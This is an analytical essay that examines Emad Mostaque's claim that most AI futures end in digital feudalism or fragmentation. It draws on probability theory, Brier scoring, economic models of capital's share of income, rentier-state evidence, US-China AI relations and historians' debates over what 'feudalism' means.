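# How likely are the different AI futures? Assigning probabilities to the end states of society

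## The claim about a hundred timelines, and what a probability of the future means

Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) often describe the long-run future of society as a short list of end states, which are ways of organising society that would last a long time once society reached them. Some also give odds, in words or as a percentage. These odds are hard to produce and check, because society will reach its end state only once, and no earlier society has handed most of its work to machines.

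In chapter 16 of *The Last Economy* (2025), *The Three Futures*, Emad Mostaque considers a hundred possible timelines that start from the present and writes that "the vast majority end in some form of feudalism or fragmentation". Mostaque is a former hedge fund manager who co-founded Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion. He now runs Intelligent Internet, which builds open-source AI systems and publishes the book online.

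In the book's introduction, *The Thousand-Day Window*, Mostaque defines this window as the period in which people can still make a meaningful choice before the change becomes irreversible. He estimates that it lasts roughly a thousand days, though it could be 800 or 1,200. A thousand days from the book's release in August 2025 would end around May 2028.

He expects one of three futures to follow. In digital feudalism a handful of firms own the core AI systems, and everyone else lives as a user on a basic income that keeps them "housed, fed, and subscribed". Mostaque calls this the default, the result of doing nothing. (He promises five corporate duchies and names four.)

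Fear causes the great fragmentation. Each national bloc builds its own AI in secret behind a separate internet, and every year of separation makes the other blocs look more threatening.

In human symbiosis, every person has their own AI agent, control is widely spread, and nobody's worth depends on having a job. Mostaque thinks this future needs a conscious choice, and his company is trying to build parts of it. His company's work gives him a reason to describe the good future as rare and urgent, though that doesn't make his odds wrong.

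### Odds on things that are "not predictions"

A few paragraphs before he gives the odds, Mostaque writes that the three futures "are not predictions." He calls them attractor states. An attractor is a state that a system moves towards from many different starting points, and those starting points make up its basin. A marble dropped anywhere inside a bowl ends up at the bottom, and you can know this without knowing where it will be dropped.

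The chapter can be read without contradiction if the list of attractors describes where society could settle and the odds are a further claim about which basin it is in or heading for. But that further claim is a prediction, and supporting it requires some idea of how large each basin is, where society now stands, and how hard events might push it. Mostaque gives no measure of any of these. In the same chapter, he also predicts that the single internet will have become many by 2028 and that a handful of corporations will own the core models by 2030.

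He describes fragmentation as a stable valley, but the path to symbiosis as a "narrow ridgeline" that takes constant effort to walk. A ridge is the opposite of a basin, since a marble on a ridge rolls off. Perhaps he means that only the path is a ridge and that it leads to a basin, in which case symbiosis would last once people reached it. But if the effort can never stop, symbiosis isn't an attractor, and only two of the three states he lists are stable.

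### Looking for the number behind "the vast majority"

Chapter 16 contains no model or tally. To support the claim that AI ownership will concentrate, Mostaque cites the network effects described in chapter 10, *The Network Prison*. That chapter does give figures, such as 0.1 percent of startups receiving 41 percent of funding and the top one percent holding half of all stocks. These figures measure how concentrated wealth and investment are now, not the probability that concentration ends in feudalism. The introduction describes each future without odds, as does the epilogue, *The Thousandth Day*, which presents the three as a cage, a fortress and a partnership.

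The closest thing to a method for producing timelines is the "Generative Engine", which Intelligent Internet presents in an appendix as a tool to simulate and shape the collective future. When Mostaque gives the odds, he doesn't cite the engine or report any runs or starting conditions. In his release post, also titled *The Last Economy*, he promised that formal proofs, empirical findings and code would follow in stages so that others could test the framework. That work may yet produce a count of timelines, but he published the claim without one.

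Mostaque also gave no odds for the three futures in his September 2025 interviews. When Nathan Labenz asked him about them in The Cognitive Revolution's *The Machines Are Taking Our Jobs*, Mostaque described each one and added that time was running out. In Tom Bilyeu's interview, which appears in The Singju Post's *Why GDP & Capitalism Is Obsolete in an AI World* (2025), Mostaque said that a decentralised symbiotic system would "probably be the best one", but this is a judgement about how good that future would be, not how likely it is.

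Mostaque has given a percentage for a different question, the probability that AI leads to catastrophe, or "P(doom)". In *Emad Mostaque Has A 50% P(Doom) & A Plan To Lower It*, he told Liron Shapira, who hosts a podcast on AI risk, that his was 50% and called the outcomes "very binary". He repeated the figure to Julian Issa in *AI Will END Democracy, And We Aren’t Going To Stop it* (2026), saying that either AI wipes out the species or a period of "infinite abundance" follows, and that at present it is a coin toss. He offered no model for this number either.

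Mostaque's 50% chance of human extinction is hard to reconcile with the book's claim that the vast majority of a hundred timelines end in feudalism or fragmentation. If extinction is a separate outcome from the three futures, those two can share at most the other 50%. The book's claim could cover only the timelines in which people survive, but then most of the surviving half would be corporate serfdom or algorithmic cold war, and Mostaque describes that half as infinite abundance. Extinction could also come later, as the way a feudal or fragmented world eventually ends, but then neither world would hardly be an end state. I suspect he answered two questions using two different lists of outcomes and never checked whether the probabilities were consistent.

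The thousand-day figure is a useful comparison because it does have a method, though a rough one. In an interview published in The Singju Post's *The Last Economy* (2025), Myriam François asked him where the figure came from. He said he had extrapolated the length of task an AI can do, along with trends in the economic value of those tasks and in test performance. A critic can check the data or question whether the trends will continue. He also told her that the window is "not about irreversibility" and concerns the economic value of people's work, though in the book he had defined it by irreversibility, so two people could agree on the date but disagree about what was supposed to happen by then.

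### A count, a belief or a call to action

Taken literally, the claim about a hundred timelines describes a frequency in a model. Somebody writes down rules for how society changes, starts from the present, lets chance vary from run to run, and sorts the hundred endings into categories. To believe the result, you would need to see the rules, the sorting criteria and the tally, and have some reason to think the model behaves like the world. You would also want more than a hundred runs. If the model's true share of bad endings were 85% (an invented figure), most batches of a hundred runs would contain between 78 and 92 bad endings. More runs would narrow that range but would not correct a mistake in the rules.

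The sentence could instead express a degree of belief. Mostaque has thought about AI and economics for years, and "a hundred timelines" may be his way of conveying how confident he is that things will go badly by default. A claim of this kind doesn't require a simulation, but it does require a number, since one reader will take "the vast majority" to mean 70% and another 99%. It also requires definitions, because "some form of" feudalism could cover a great deal, arguably including the present. Readers would also need his reasons, and his record on other forecasts to judge how far to trust his confidence when those reasons are inconclusive.

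The hundred timelines may instead be a figure of speech meant to urge action. The surrounding text supports this reading. Right after giving the odds, Mostaque asks how such a rare future could win, and he answers with a strategy he calls nucleation. Small "Symbiotic Zones" (cities, companies or networks) would succeed so visibly that others copy them, much as a crystal grows from a single point. The chapter ends with a call to build the first zones.

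A call to action rests on conditional claims. In the introduction, Mostaque says that feudalism follows if people change nothing, fragmentation if nations panic, and symbiosis if people "consciously evolve". If those links hold, the odds of each future are the odds of the response that leads to it, and a reader who acts on the book changes them. Readers would then need evidence that the action works.

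Suppose fifty zones each have an independent 2% chance of setting off the spread. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. With five zones it is about 10%. Real zones would not be independent, since the same law or recession could make them all fail. But if nucleation works as Mostaque describes, the share of good timelines still depends heavily on how many people try, so there is no fixed share for him to report.

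I think the reading that best fits the page is that the claim is a call to action, backed by a sincere but rough degree of belief. He introduces the odds as a matter of being "brutally honest", so it would be unfair to treat them as pure rhetoric. But he offers nothing to support a literal count of timelines.

### What a probability means when there is only one try

On the frequency view, which the mathematician Richard von Mises defended in the 1920s, probability belongs to a long series of repeated trials, such as a thousand coin tosses. It makes no sense on this view to speak of the probability of a single event, such as how this century turns out. Mostaque supplies the missing repetitions by imagining a hundred timelines, but ninety-nine of them are copies of the present that no one will ever observe, so he is stating a belief as if it were a count.

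Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, working separately in the 1920s and 1930s, treated probability as a degree of belief, measured by the bets a person would accept. This definition works even for events that can happen only once. For example, a ticket might pay £1 if society ends in feudalism or fragmentation and nothing otherwise. If 85p is the price at which you would be equally happy to buy or sell the ticket, your degree of belief in that outcome is 85%.

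The bets still constrain your probabilities. If you price tickets on a partition, which is a list of outcomes that don't overlap and leave nothing out, your prices must add up to £1. If they add up to £1.20, someone can sell you the whole set for £1.20 and pay back only £1 whatever happens. Somebody who paid 85p for the feudalism-or-fragmentation ticket and 50p for a ticket on extinction, with the two outcomes kept separate, would have spent £1.35 to get back at most £1.

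That tests only consistency. A person's prices can be perfectly consistent even if the person knows nothing about the subject, so the prices must also be compared with what happens.

### Calibration and the Brier score

The comparison becomes possible when a forecaster gives probabilities for many events, even if each event is a one-off. The events can be as different as an election, a merger and a drought. A forecaster is well calibrated if the stated probabilities match the frequencies, so that about 70% of the events they call 70% likely happen. A 90% forecast of a one-off event then has a fairly concrete meaning, because it groups the event with others the forecaster calls 90% likely, and we can check their record to see how often such events happen.

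Calibration alone is too easy to achieve. In a town where it rains on 30 days out of 100, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated and no help to anyone with washing to hang out. The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, penalises this. In its common form for yes-or-no events, it is the squared gap between the stated probability *p* and the outcome *o* (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), averaged over *N* forecasts:

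$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

Lower scores are better. A 90% forecast scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if the event happens and (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 if it does not. A 50% forecast always scores 0.25. The rain forecaster who says 30% every day averages 0.21. Suppose a rival says 90% on 30 of the days, and it rains on 27 of them. On the other 70 days the rival says 4%, and it rains on 3. The rival is about as well calibrated but averages roughly 0.06, because the rival can tell the wet days from the dry ones.

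The score also makes exaggeration expensive. If you believe an event has probability *p* and announce *q*, your expected score is

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = p(1-p) + (q-p)^2$$

The last term is the penalty for stating a probability other than the one you believe, and it is zero only when *q* equals *p*. A writer who privately thinks a bad future is 60% likely but says 90% to rouse the reader raises the expected score from 0.24 to 0.33. Someone writing a call to action may think the exaggeration is worth that penalty, but a forecaster wouldn't.

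A single outcome is limited evidence of who forecasts better. Suppose one person gives feudalism or fragmentation a 90% chance and another gives it 60%. If it happens, they score 0.01 and 0.16, but the first person thought it only one and a half times as probable as the second did, which is weak grounds for preferring the first. If it doesn't happen, the evidence favours the second person by four to one, which is stronger but still well short of proof, since things with a 10% chance do happen.

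"The vast majority" can't enter such a comparison until someone turns it into a number, sets a deadline, and decides in advance how to judge what happened. Mostaque's dated statements come closer. "By 2028 there will be many internets" could be a forecasting question once someone decides what counts as a separate internet, and so could his statement about the ownership of the core models by 2030. He writes "will" and gives no probability for either. Read as 99%, each statement would score 0.0001 if it came true and 0.98 if it did not.

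## Why feudalism or fragmentation might be the default

Mostaque says that digital feudalism is the default and that the great fragmentation is the "fear response". Anyone who agrees has to explain how the ordinary decisions of companies, workers, voters and governments would together produce either one.

The usual argument for feudalism is that large AI companies have advantages that let them pull ahead and stay ahead. Their machines would take over most work, so people could no longer bargain by withholding their labour. Governments would then get their money from the companies and have less reason to look after everyone else.

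Fragmentation might be the default because governments fear that a rival will build powerful AI first. They hide their research, keep advanced chips from the rival and cut their networks off from it, which makes the rival do the same.

### Does ownership of AI concentrate by itself?

Mostaque's network argument in *The Three Futures* begins with preferential attachment, the tendency of newcomers to connect to whoever already has the most connections. He adds a feedback loop that he thinks AI makes much stronger, in which users produce data, the data improves the model, and the better model attracts more users. His example is Google, which learns from 8.5 billion searches a day that its competitors never see. He calls the result a "gravitational collapse toward monopoly".

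Preferential attachment alone doesn't produce a monopoly. Suppose, for illustration, that two firms split a market 60 to 40, and each new customer picks a firm with a probability equal to its share. The bigger firm wins 60% of new customers on average, so its expected share stays at 60%. If the probability is instead proportional to the square of each firm's share, the bigger firm wins 0.36/(0.36 + 0.16), or about 69%, of new customers on average, and its lead tends to grow until it has nearly the whole market. Mostaque's argument therefore works only if the data loop gives a leader more than its proportional share of new customers.

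The history of chatbots is some evidence against a loop that strong. OpenAI took the lead when it released ChatGPT in 2022, though it had neither Google's searches nor Meta's social networks. Anthropic and xAI, founded in 2021 and 2023, soon had competitive models too. Mostaque's list of future duchies includes Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon but none of these three newcomers. But the newcomers needed the giants' money. Microsoft owns a large stake in OpenAI, and both Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, so a newcomer can build the best model while the same few companies keep much of the ownership.

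Two announcements from one week in January 2025 point towards different outcomes, the first towards fragmentation and the second towards feudalism. The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that anyone could download and run. R1 came close to OpenAI's o1 on tests of mathematics and coding about four months after OpenAI previewed o1, and DeepSeek charged less than a twentieth of the price. The next day OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle announced Stargate, a plan to spend $500 billion on data centres over four years.

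R1 is evidence that a lead in models can be short and hard to charge for. We can't infer the usual length of the gap from one release, but a data loop that locked competitors out should have prevented R1. Stargate is evidence that concentration may instead come from owning chips and data centres. A free model is little use to someone who can't afford the machines to run it, and very few organisations can raise money on Stargate's scale.

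Courts can also interfere with the loop. In 2024 the American judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly in search, and in September 2025 he ordered it to share some of its search data with competitors. Mostaque thinks competitors can never get this kind of data. But antitrust law is slow. The order came almost five years after the government sued, which is longer than Mostaque's thousand-day window.

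Mostaque himself says that the network prison is "not absolute" and that old hubs are weakening. He cites as precedents the Reformation, which broke the Catholic Church's hold on religious authority, and the internet, which let anyone publish. He presents these as reasons to build new networks, but they also suggest that monopolies can fall to competitors who are not trying to save society.

### What full automation does to wages

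Concentrated ownership doesn't necessarily make other people poor. Two private firms grow 60–80% of America's carrots, but this barely affects income inequality because carrots are a tiny part of income (Trammell and Patel, *Capital in the 22nd Century*). Who owns capital (machines, buildings and everything else productive besides labour) would matter much more if nearly all income went to its owners. Historically, capital owners have received between 20% and 40% of income in developed countries.

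Wages have held up because capital and labour need each other. A third hammer is not much use to someone with two hands, so as hammers pile up, each one earns less and hands become more valuable. Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily capital can replace labour. In a standard model where each is paid what an extra unit of it adds to production,

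$$\frac{\text{capital income}}{\text{labour income}} = \frac{a}{1-a}\left(\frac{K}{L}\right)^{(\sigma-1)/\sigma}$$

where *K* is the amount of capital, *L* the amount of labour, and *a* a fixed weight for capital's importance in production. Everything turns on whether σ is above or below 1. As an illustration, take *a* = 0.4, start with equal amounts of capital and labour, and multiply capital a hundredfold while technology stays the same. If σ is 2, capital's share of income rises from 40% to 87%. If σ is 0.5, it falls below 1%.

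The economist Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that σ had long been above 1, so the rich would keep pulling ahead unless wars or taxes stopped them. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past, citing a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies that found very robust evidence that capital does not easily replace labour in the United States. But they expect him to be right about the future, because once robots and computers can do every job, including building more robots, extra capital will no longer need workers and the owners' share of income will approach 100%.

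Trammell and Patel suggest that the Gini coefficient for income would be something like 0.95 after full automation, even if everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same return. The coefficient runs from 0 (everyone has the same income) to 1 (one person has it all). It is 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution, and the highest figure on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. About 42% of Americans own no stocks, and the poorest half hold about half of their wealth in housing, which doesn't help build or run AI. Ordinary savers also can't easily buy into private companies, whose share of American corporate capital has grown from 8% in 2000 to 19%.

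Labour's share of American GDP has stayed at around 60% for over a century, according to *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025). This doesn't refute Trammell and Patel, since every machine in that century needed people to run it. But the loss of bargaining power is therefore a forecast about a new kind of machine, and can't be extrapolated from an existing trend.

*Capital in the 22nd Century* supports the forecast of feudalism only if automation is also nearly complete. If AI makes most things cheap but some essential work still needs people, spending shifts towards that work (the Baumol effect), and Trammell and Patel accept that labour's share of income could then rise. Workers could do rather well for a long time before automation reaches that point.

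How long the stretch lasts depends on how fast firms adopt AI. After the first power stations opened, American factories took about forty years to get half of their mechanical power from electricity, partly because they had to rebuild around the new motors. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual-disempowerment scenarios, identifies uninterrupted technological progress as one of their shared assumptions. Slow adoption would give voters and courts more time to respond.

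But some harm could arrive early. Kulveit and colleagues describe "anticipatory disinvestment", in which people stop training for jobs they expect machines to take and firms stop paying to train them. The expectation then helps bring about automation, because people who might have competed with the machines lack the skills to do so.

### Would governments still need their citizens?

A population without wages could still vote itself an income, so the argument for feudalism depends on governments no longer responding to ordinary people. In their essay series *The Intelligence Curse*, Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine try to explain why this would happen. They write that powerful organisations look after people because people bring in money and can threaten those organisations' hold on power. A government that relies on taxes from workers gains by building schools, but if AI companies supply most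 of its revenue, the schools no longer pay for themselves.

Drago and Laine compare this future to rentier states, which live on income from oil or minerals instead of taxing their citizens. Kulveit and colleagues make the same comparison and extend it to the army, the police and the courts. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and officials can apply a harsh law gently, but automating their work would remove those checks. Kulveit and colleagues think a government's everyday dependence on its citizens may protect them more than elections do. If so, a country could keep its elections while its government became much less responsive to its citizens.

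The record of rentier states is mixed. By Drago and Laine's figures, Norway gets about 30% of its state revenue from oil, and the Democratic Republic of the Congo gets about a third of its revenue from mining. Norway has saved over $300,000 per person in a public fund. In Congo, nearly three quarters of the population lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024. Part of the difference is that Norway's oil is worth far more per person than Congo's minerals, but Norway also had a stable democracy and an honest civil service before it found oil.

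Oman and Equatorial Guinea make a fairer comparison, because from 1995 to 2014 both earned just over $8,000 per person from natural resources and both were autocracies. Child deaths in Oman fell from 159 per thousand live births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whose work Drago and Laine cite, attribute Oman's generosity to its rulers' fear of revolt.

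Drago and Laine don't think this escape would survive advanced AI, since surveillance and cheap autonomous drones could make revolt hopeless. They place more hope in countries that are already democratic, citing research finding that strong democracies did not become less democratic after discovering oil. The dispute is then over whether today's democracies are strong enough to last through the change.

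*The Great Compression* (2026), a preprint that hasn't been peer reviewed, cites Freedom House's finding that global freedom declined for the twentieth year in a row, with 54 countries getting worse and 35 getting better. It also cites a count of 92 autocracies and 87 democracies by the V-Dem Institute, a research group that measures democracy. The preprint treats this record as strong evidence that the post-war order is breaking up irreversibly, but twenty years of decline could also be part of a long downswing that later reverses. Most of the decline also came before AI could do many people's jobs, so AI can't have caused it. The danger is that AI will arrive while the kinds of institutions that protected Norway are weakening elsewhere.

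Pensioners are evidence against the claim that people who don't work have no power. Most of them earn no wages, yet in many rich democracies they receive large public pensions that politicians are afraid to cut, because people keep their votes when they stop working. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that pensioners live among workers who expect to retire one day and whose labour the state still needs. The example weakens their argument but doesn't refute it, since no country has yet had an electorate in which almost nobody works.

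Taxation is the most direct remedy, and full automation makes it easier in one way. Governments keep taxes down partly so that people have a reason to work hard, and Trammell and Patel note that this concern disappears once machines do the work. But capital can leave. Suppose an investor has equal amounts of capital in two countries and, when one raises its tax, puts all new investment in the other. At a 5% return, the low-tax country takes around a decade to have twice as much of the investor's capital as the high-tax one. At the 100% return that an economy of self-building robot factories might offer, it takes no more than a year. Trammell and Patel conclude that a progressive tax on capital would need to be global.

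In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, Albrecht (2026) separates Trammell and Patel's prediction that labour's share goes to zero from their claim that a global tax would then be essentially the only way to contain inequality. Someone can accept the prediction and still look for other remedies. Trammell and Patel discuss a few, such as making it easier for small savers to pool their money and invest in fast-growing private firms.

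Even people who expect governments to fail disagree about what follows. In Mostaque's scenario, the digital serfs get a basic income. Drago and Laine doubt that they would, because a country that taxed its AI companies to pay for one could fall behind its rivals. *The Great Compression* predicts that the owners would pay just enough to prevent unrest. But it also predicts that their weapons and surveillance would make revolt ineffective, in which case it's unclear why they would pay anything. Kulveit and colleagues warn that the owners might not stay in charge either, since companies that keep humans overseeing their AI systems may lose to companies that don't. The same pressures could eventually take society past feudalism to a world in which no human has much control.

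### Fear, secrecy and separate networks

Mostaque's argument for fragmentation depends on governments believing that, in his words, whoever achieves AGI (artificial general intelligence, a system that can do nearly any mental work a person can) "first wins forever". It doesn't require monopoly or unemployment. A government that believes this has a reason to race, and therefore to keep discoveries secret and deny its rivals chips. People who no longer share research or technology then have less reason to share an internet. Mostaque traces the path from China's Great Firewall through the American CHIPS Act, which subsidises domestic chip factories, to Europe's push for digital sovereignty.

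Mostaque thinks the blocs' growing fear of each other makes fragmentation stable. But they are racing because they believe the first to build AGI wins forever, and if that is true, the cold war ends as soon as somebody wins. If being first turns out to matter less, governments may discover this and relax. *Multipolar AI is Underrated*, a post that argues for futures with many centres of power, warns of a worse possibility, that rivals might attack first if they thought one project was about to take over. A long standoff is possible, as the nuclear one was, but only if the advantage from AGI is big enough to keep the blocs afraid and nobody can seize it.

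Chip controls partly fit Mostaque's account. The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. In April 2025 it extended the restrictions to the H20, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier rules, but it reversed that decision in the summer. In December President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers, with the US government taking a quarter of the proceeds. If fear alone drove the controls, they should have kept getting tighter, so sales revenue and diplomacy evidently give the government reasons to loosen them.

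Secrecy is also less complete than the argument implies. DeepSeek published R1's weights and a paper on how it trained the model when American officials were already describing AI as a race with China. A company that is behind has good reasons to be open, since free models attract users and outside developers, but it may stop being open if it takes the lead.

In September 2026 the U.S. and Chinese governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it would meet by November. The governments also promised a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. In the official statements, both quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), Washington calls the talks the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and Beijing calls them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

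On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced AI models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He said the United States wanted "to de-risk, not to decouple", but also that nobody should have illusions about the two countries' differences. Trump and Xi were due to continue the dialogue in Shenzhen the following week. In September, Trump had said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

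The fear is real, but it has not stopped the two governments from cooperating. Their cooperation may be weak evidence against fragmentation, though. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, and the Cold War lasted another quarter of a century. Even two hostile blocs with separate internets would want a channel for handling incidents, because it lowers the risk of a catastrophic misunderstanding. Shared technical standards, joint research or a lasting relaxation of chip controls would be stronger evidence.

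### Hammond's route from weak governments to private rule

In the third part of *AI and Leviathan* (2023), Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, describes a "techno-feudalist timeline" in which fragmentation produces feudalism. He supposes that AI improves quickly while the American government changes little or not at all. Slow governments then break up or retreat to a few core tasks, and private companies take over the rest, including much of the security.

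The mechanism is transaction costs, which are the costs of finding people to deal with, agreeing terms and checking that they keep their word. Governments license taxis partly because passengers can't easily tell a good driver from a dangerous one. Ride-sharing apps solved much of that problem with ratings and tracking, and by Hammond's figures, taxis' share of trips in markets such as New York fell from about 90% to about 10% in five years. He expects AI to cause similar shifts in schooling, product safety, policing and civil courts.

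In his scenario, cyberattacks and the value of AI set off a global rush to nationalise computing and telecoms by 2027, and the internet starts to split. In the early 2030s, tax revenue falls as income moves from labour to capital, AI-assisted lawsuits overwhelm the courts, and people turn to private arbitration. Later that decade, many families leave public schools, and the federal government becomes little more than a manager of contracts. After 2040, cities reincorporate as company towns with checkpoints at their limits, and America is an "archipelago of micro-jurisdictions" that would otherwise be a failed state.

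In Hammond's scenario a country fragments internally, whereas in Mostaque's the world splits into blocs. Mostaque expects a handful of companies to rule everyone, but Hammond's private providers compete for residents, who can leave if they dislike the rules. Both scenarios could reasonably count as feudalism, but evidence for one isn't necessarily evidence for the other. For example, if open models and cheap AI broke up the big companies, Mostaque's version would become less likely, while Hammond's small private jurisdictions could run themselves more easily.

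Hammond expects open-weight models to thrive but fall further behind proprietary ones around 2028–2031, partly because each further improvement needs so much more computing power. That forecast can be checked, but his assumption that governments will hardly adapt is harder to test. He also allows for exceptions, expecting some countries to become high-tech open societies on the model of Estonia, which runs most of its public services online. AI lowers costs for tax offices and courts as well as for companies, so the outcome depends on which of them adopts it faster. Hammond calls his account informed speculation and says that, ideally, political leaders would rapidly reform their institutions to keep pace with AI.

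### Strong pressures and unknown odds

Technology has shifted power in both directions before. In a Bronze Age example that Drago and Laine retell, bronze was so scarce that only a small elite of charioteers could carry bronze weapons, and they dominated everyone else. Iron was plentiful enough to arm whole armies, so power spread out and inequality fell. AI resembles bronze in that few can fund a $500 billion data centre programme, but it also resembles iron in that anyone can download some models.

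Drago and Laine concede that incentives don't guarantee an outcome, because cultures and institutions have a great deal of inertia, but they think incentives determine the outcome in the long run. Two people could accept every mechanism they describe and still disagree widely, with one giving feudalism a 20% chance because they expect automation to be slow and democracies to tax the owners of automation, and the other giving it 90%. They would disagree about how strong the pressures are relative to the resistance, which none of these authors measures.

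The pressures towards the two futures also affect each other. Rival blocs would find it hard to agree on a global tax on capital, so fragmentation could remove one of the main defences against feudalism. But a government in an arms race may not want a private company to control its most important weapon. If it nationalised the leading AI companies, it would end Mostaque's corporate duchies and probably deepen the division between blocs. Whether more fear between blocs makes feudalism more or less likely depends on which effect is stronger, so turning these arguments into odds would require estimating both.

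## Defining the end states, and how the list changes the numbers

If one person gives feudalism a 20% chance and another gives it 90%, they may disagree about the future, or they may only define feudalism differently. To find out which, they would first have to agree on what would count as feudalism and by what date it would have to arrive.

Before an outcome can carry a probability, it must be observable, so that two people who disagree about everything else could give the same ruling on the same facts. It must also have a date, because a forecaster who says only that society will become feudal can always ask for more time. When someone gives odds on several futures at once, as Mostaque does, the outcomes must form a partition, meaning that they don't overlap and the list is complete.

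Mostaque claims that his list is complete. In the introduction that Intelligent Internet publishes online, he writes that "only three stable configurations are possible" and that everything else is an unstable transition. He compares the three futures to electron orbitals, the only patterns in which an electron can persist around an atom. Physicists derive the orbitals from an equation, but Mostaque does not derive the three futures in the introduction.

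His dated statements about separate internets and corporate owners still need thresholds, since he doesn't say how many companies make a handful.

### Historians and the word "feudalism"

Mostaque borrows the word "feudalism" from the Middle Ages, but historians have argued for decades about whether it describes anything, so the medieval case gives a forecaster less guidance than one might expect about what to look for. Brown (1974) complained in *The Tyranny of a Construct* that historians had countless definitions of the word, some of them contradictory. She quoted the Victorian legal historian Frederic William Maitland, who told his students that the phrase "feudal system" had become so vague that one could call England the most or the least feudalised of all countries, and could say that William the Conqueror had introduced the feudal system or suppressed it.

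Later historians did hold both views. In 1957 R. H. C. Davis described William's England as "the best and simplest example of a feudal monarchy". Six years later H. G. Richardson and G. O. Sayles concluded that it wasn't feudal, because they took feudalism to mean that a king shares his sovereignty with his lords, and English kings had kept theirs. All three were experts writing about the same country, with nine hundred years of hindsight.

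Brown wanted historians to drop "feudalism" and to use "feudal" only when writing about fiefs, the estates that people held from a lord. She warned that anyone who uses the word "feudalism" soon starts ranking societies by how closely they match an oversimplified model. A forecaster who asks whether the world of 2040 will be feudal has to judge how closely it will match such a model.

Susan Reynolds went further in *Fiefs and Vassals* (1994). She worked through medieval records country by country, asking what can be learned from them about property without first assuming that feudalism existed. She concluded, as Fred Cheyette explains in his half of *Two Reviews of Susan Reynolds*, that historians had been reading these records through a framework scholars devised in the sixteenth century. Cheyette thought she had read some of the records too quickly and that her more extreme statements undermined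 her case, because if a word's meaning can't carry over from one document to another, it's hard to know what the word doesn't mean.

Cheyette gives the example of families around Montpellier in the twelfth century who gave their castles outright to the local lord, who granted them back as fiefs in return for an oath of loyalty. He found signs that a family's heirs would later make the same outright gift of the same castle, which makes no sense if the original gift had transferred it for good. He suggests that the ritual mattered because it renewed a personal relationship, and that asking who held which property rights misses the point. A definition of digital feudalism based only on who owns the models could similarly miss who controls them.

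*Feudalism as a Contested Concept in Historical Political Economy* points out that social scientists still use the word, and cites a 2013 paper by Lisa Blaydes and Eric Chaney on Europe's "feudal revolution". That paper compared how long Christian and Muslim rulers stayed in power, which historians can check even if they dislike its title.

Mostaque mixes two older meanings of feudalism. His five duchies come from the feudalism of lords and vassals, and his digital serfs come from the feudalism of peasants who owed dues to a landlord. Feudalism is also a kind of fragmentation on the definition that Richardson and Sayles used, in which sovereignty breaks up among many lords, so the two terms overlapped before anyone applied them to AI.

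### Has it already happened?

In *Technofeudalism* (2023), the economist Yanis Varoufakis argues that capitalism is already dead. He writes that digital platforms have replaced markets, and rent has replaced profit as the economy's driving force. Sellers pay this "cloud rent" for access to the platforms. In his account, the owners of factories and railways have become vassals of the platforms' owners, and everyone else is a serf whose unpaid labour adds to the platform owners' wealth. He says the book isn't about chatbots taking people's jobs. He blames this change on the privatisation of the internet and the way governments and central banks responded to the 2008 financial crisis.

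The writer Evgeny Morozov, in *Critique of Techno-Feudal Reason*, called the popularity of "feudal-speak" a "testament to intellectual weakness". In his view, left-wing thinkers use feudal imagery because they can no longer make sense of capitalism with their own theory. He told Jacobin (2023) that capitalism hasn't ended and that Marxists misread it because they still picture a factory. In December 2025, the economist Cédric Durand (2025), in *Where is Digital Technology Taking Us?*, defended the idea of techno-feudalism against a new attack that Morozov had published that August.

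Both sides agree that the platforms are enormous. Suppose an app store keeps 30% of every sale. Varoufakis would call this rent, like the share of the harvest that a tenant owes for using the land. Someone on Morozov's side could call it the return on a large investment in software. Both would accept the same figure in the company's accounts, and no further figure would settle their disagreement.

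If a forecasting question asked whether the economy will be technofeudal in 2040, Varoufakis could already answer yes today, while Morozov might answer no even if the economy turned out exactly as Varoufakis predicted. The probability would then depend mostly on who was judging. Before using a definition, forecasters should therefore check whether society already meets it. If it does, the forecast is about whether the present will continue rather than whether AI will transform society.

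### Mixtures and missing futures

Mark Pesce's *Notes on Digital Feudalism* objects to Mostaque's book on the grounds that "the future is never all one thing". Pesce expects digital feudalism to be one part of a mixture. He thinks that most people on a basic income might watch endless AI-made videos, but that some would make art and others would care for people, much as monks and nuns have done. Their worth wouldn't depend on having a job, which is part of Mostaque's description of symbiosis. A single society could therefore look feudal in who owns the machines and symbiotic in how some of its people live.

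Mixtures cause trouble for anyone who adds up the odds. Suppose, as an illustration, that feudalism has a 60% chance, fragmentation has a 50% chance, and there is a 35% chance of both together, with a few companies ruling inside each bloc. The chance of feudalism or fragmentation is then

$$60\% + 50\% - 35\% = 75\%$$

A forecaster who ignored the overlap would get a total of 110%. Putting every mixed future under a single heading would avoid that error, but the odds of feudalism alone would then depend on which heading the forecaster chose for the mixtures.

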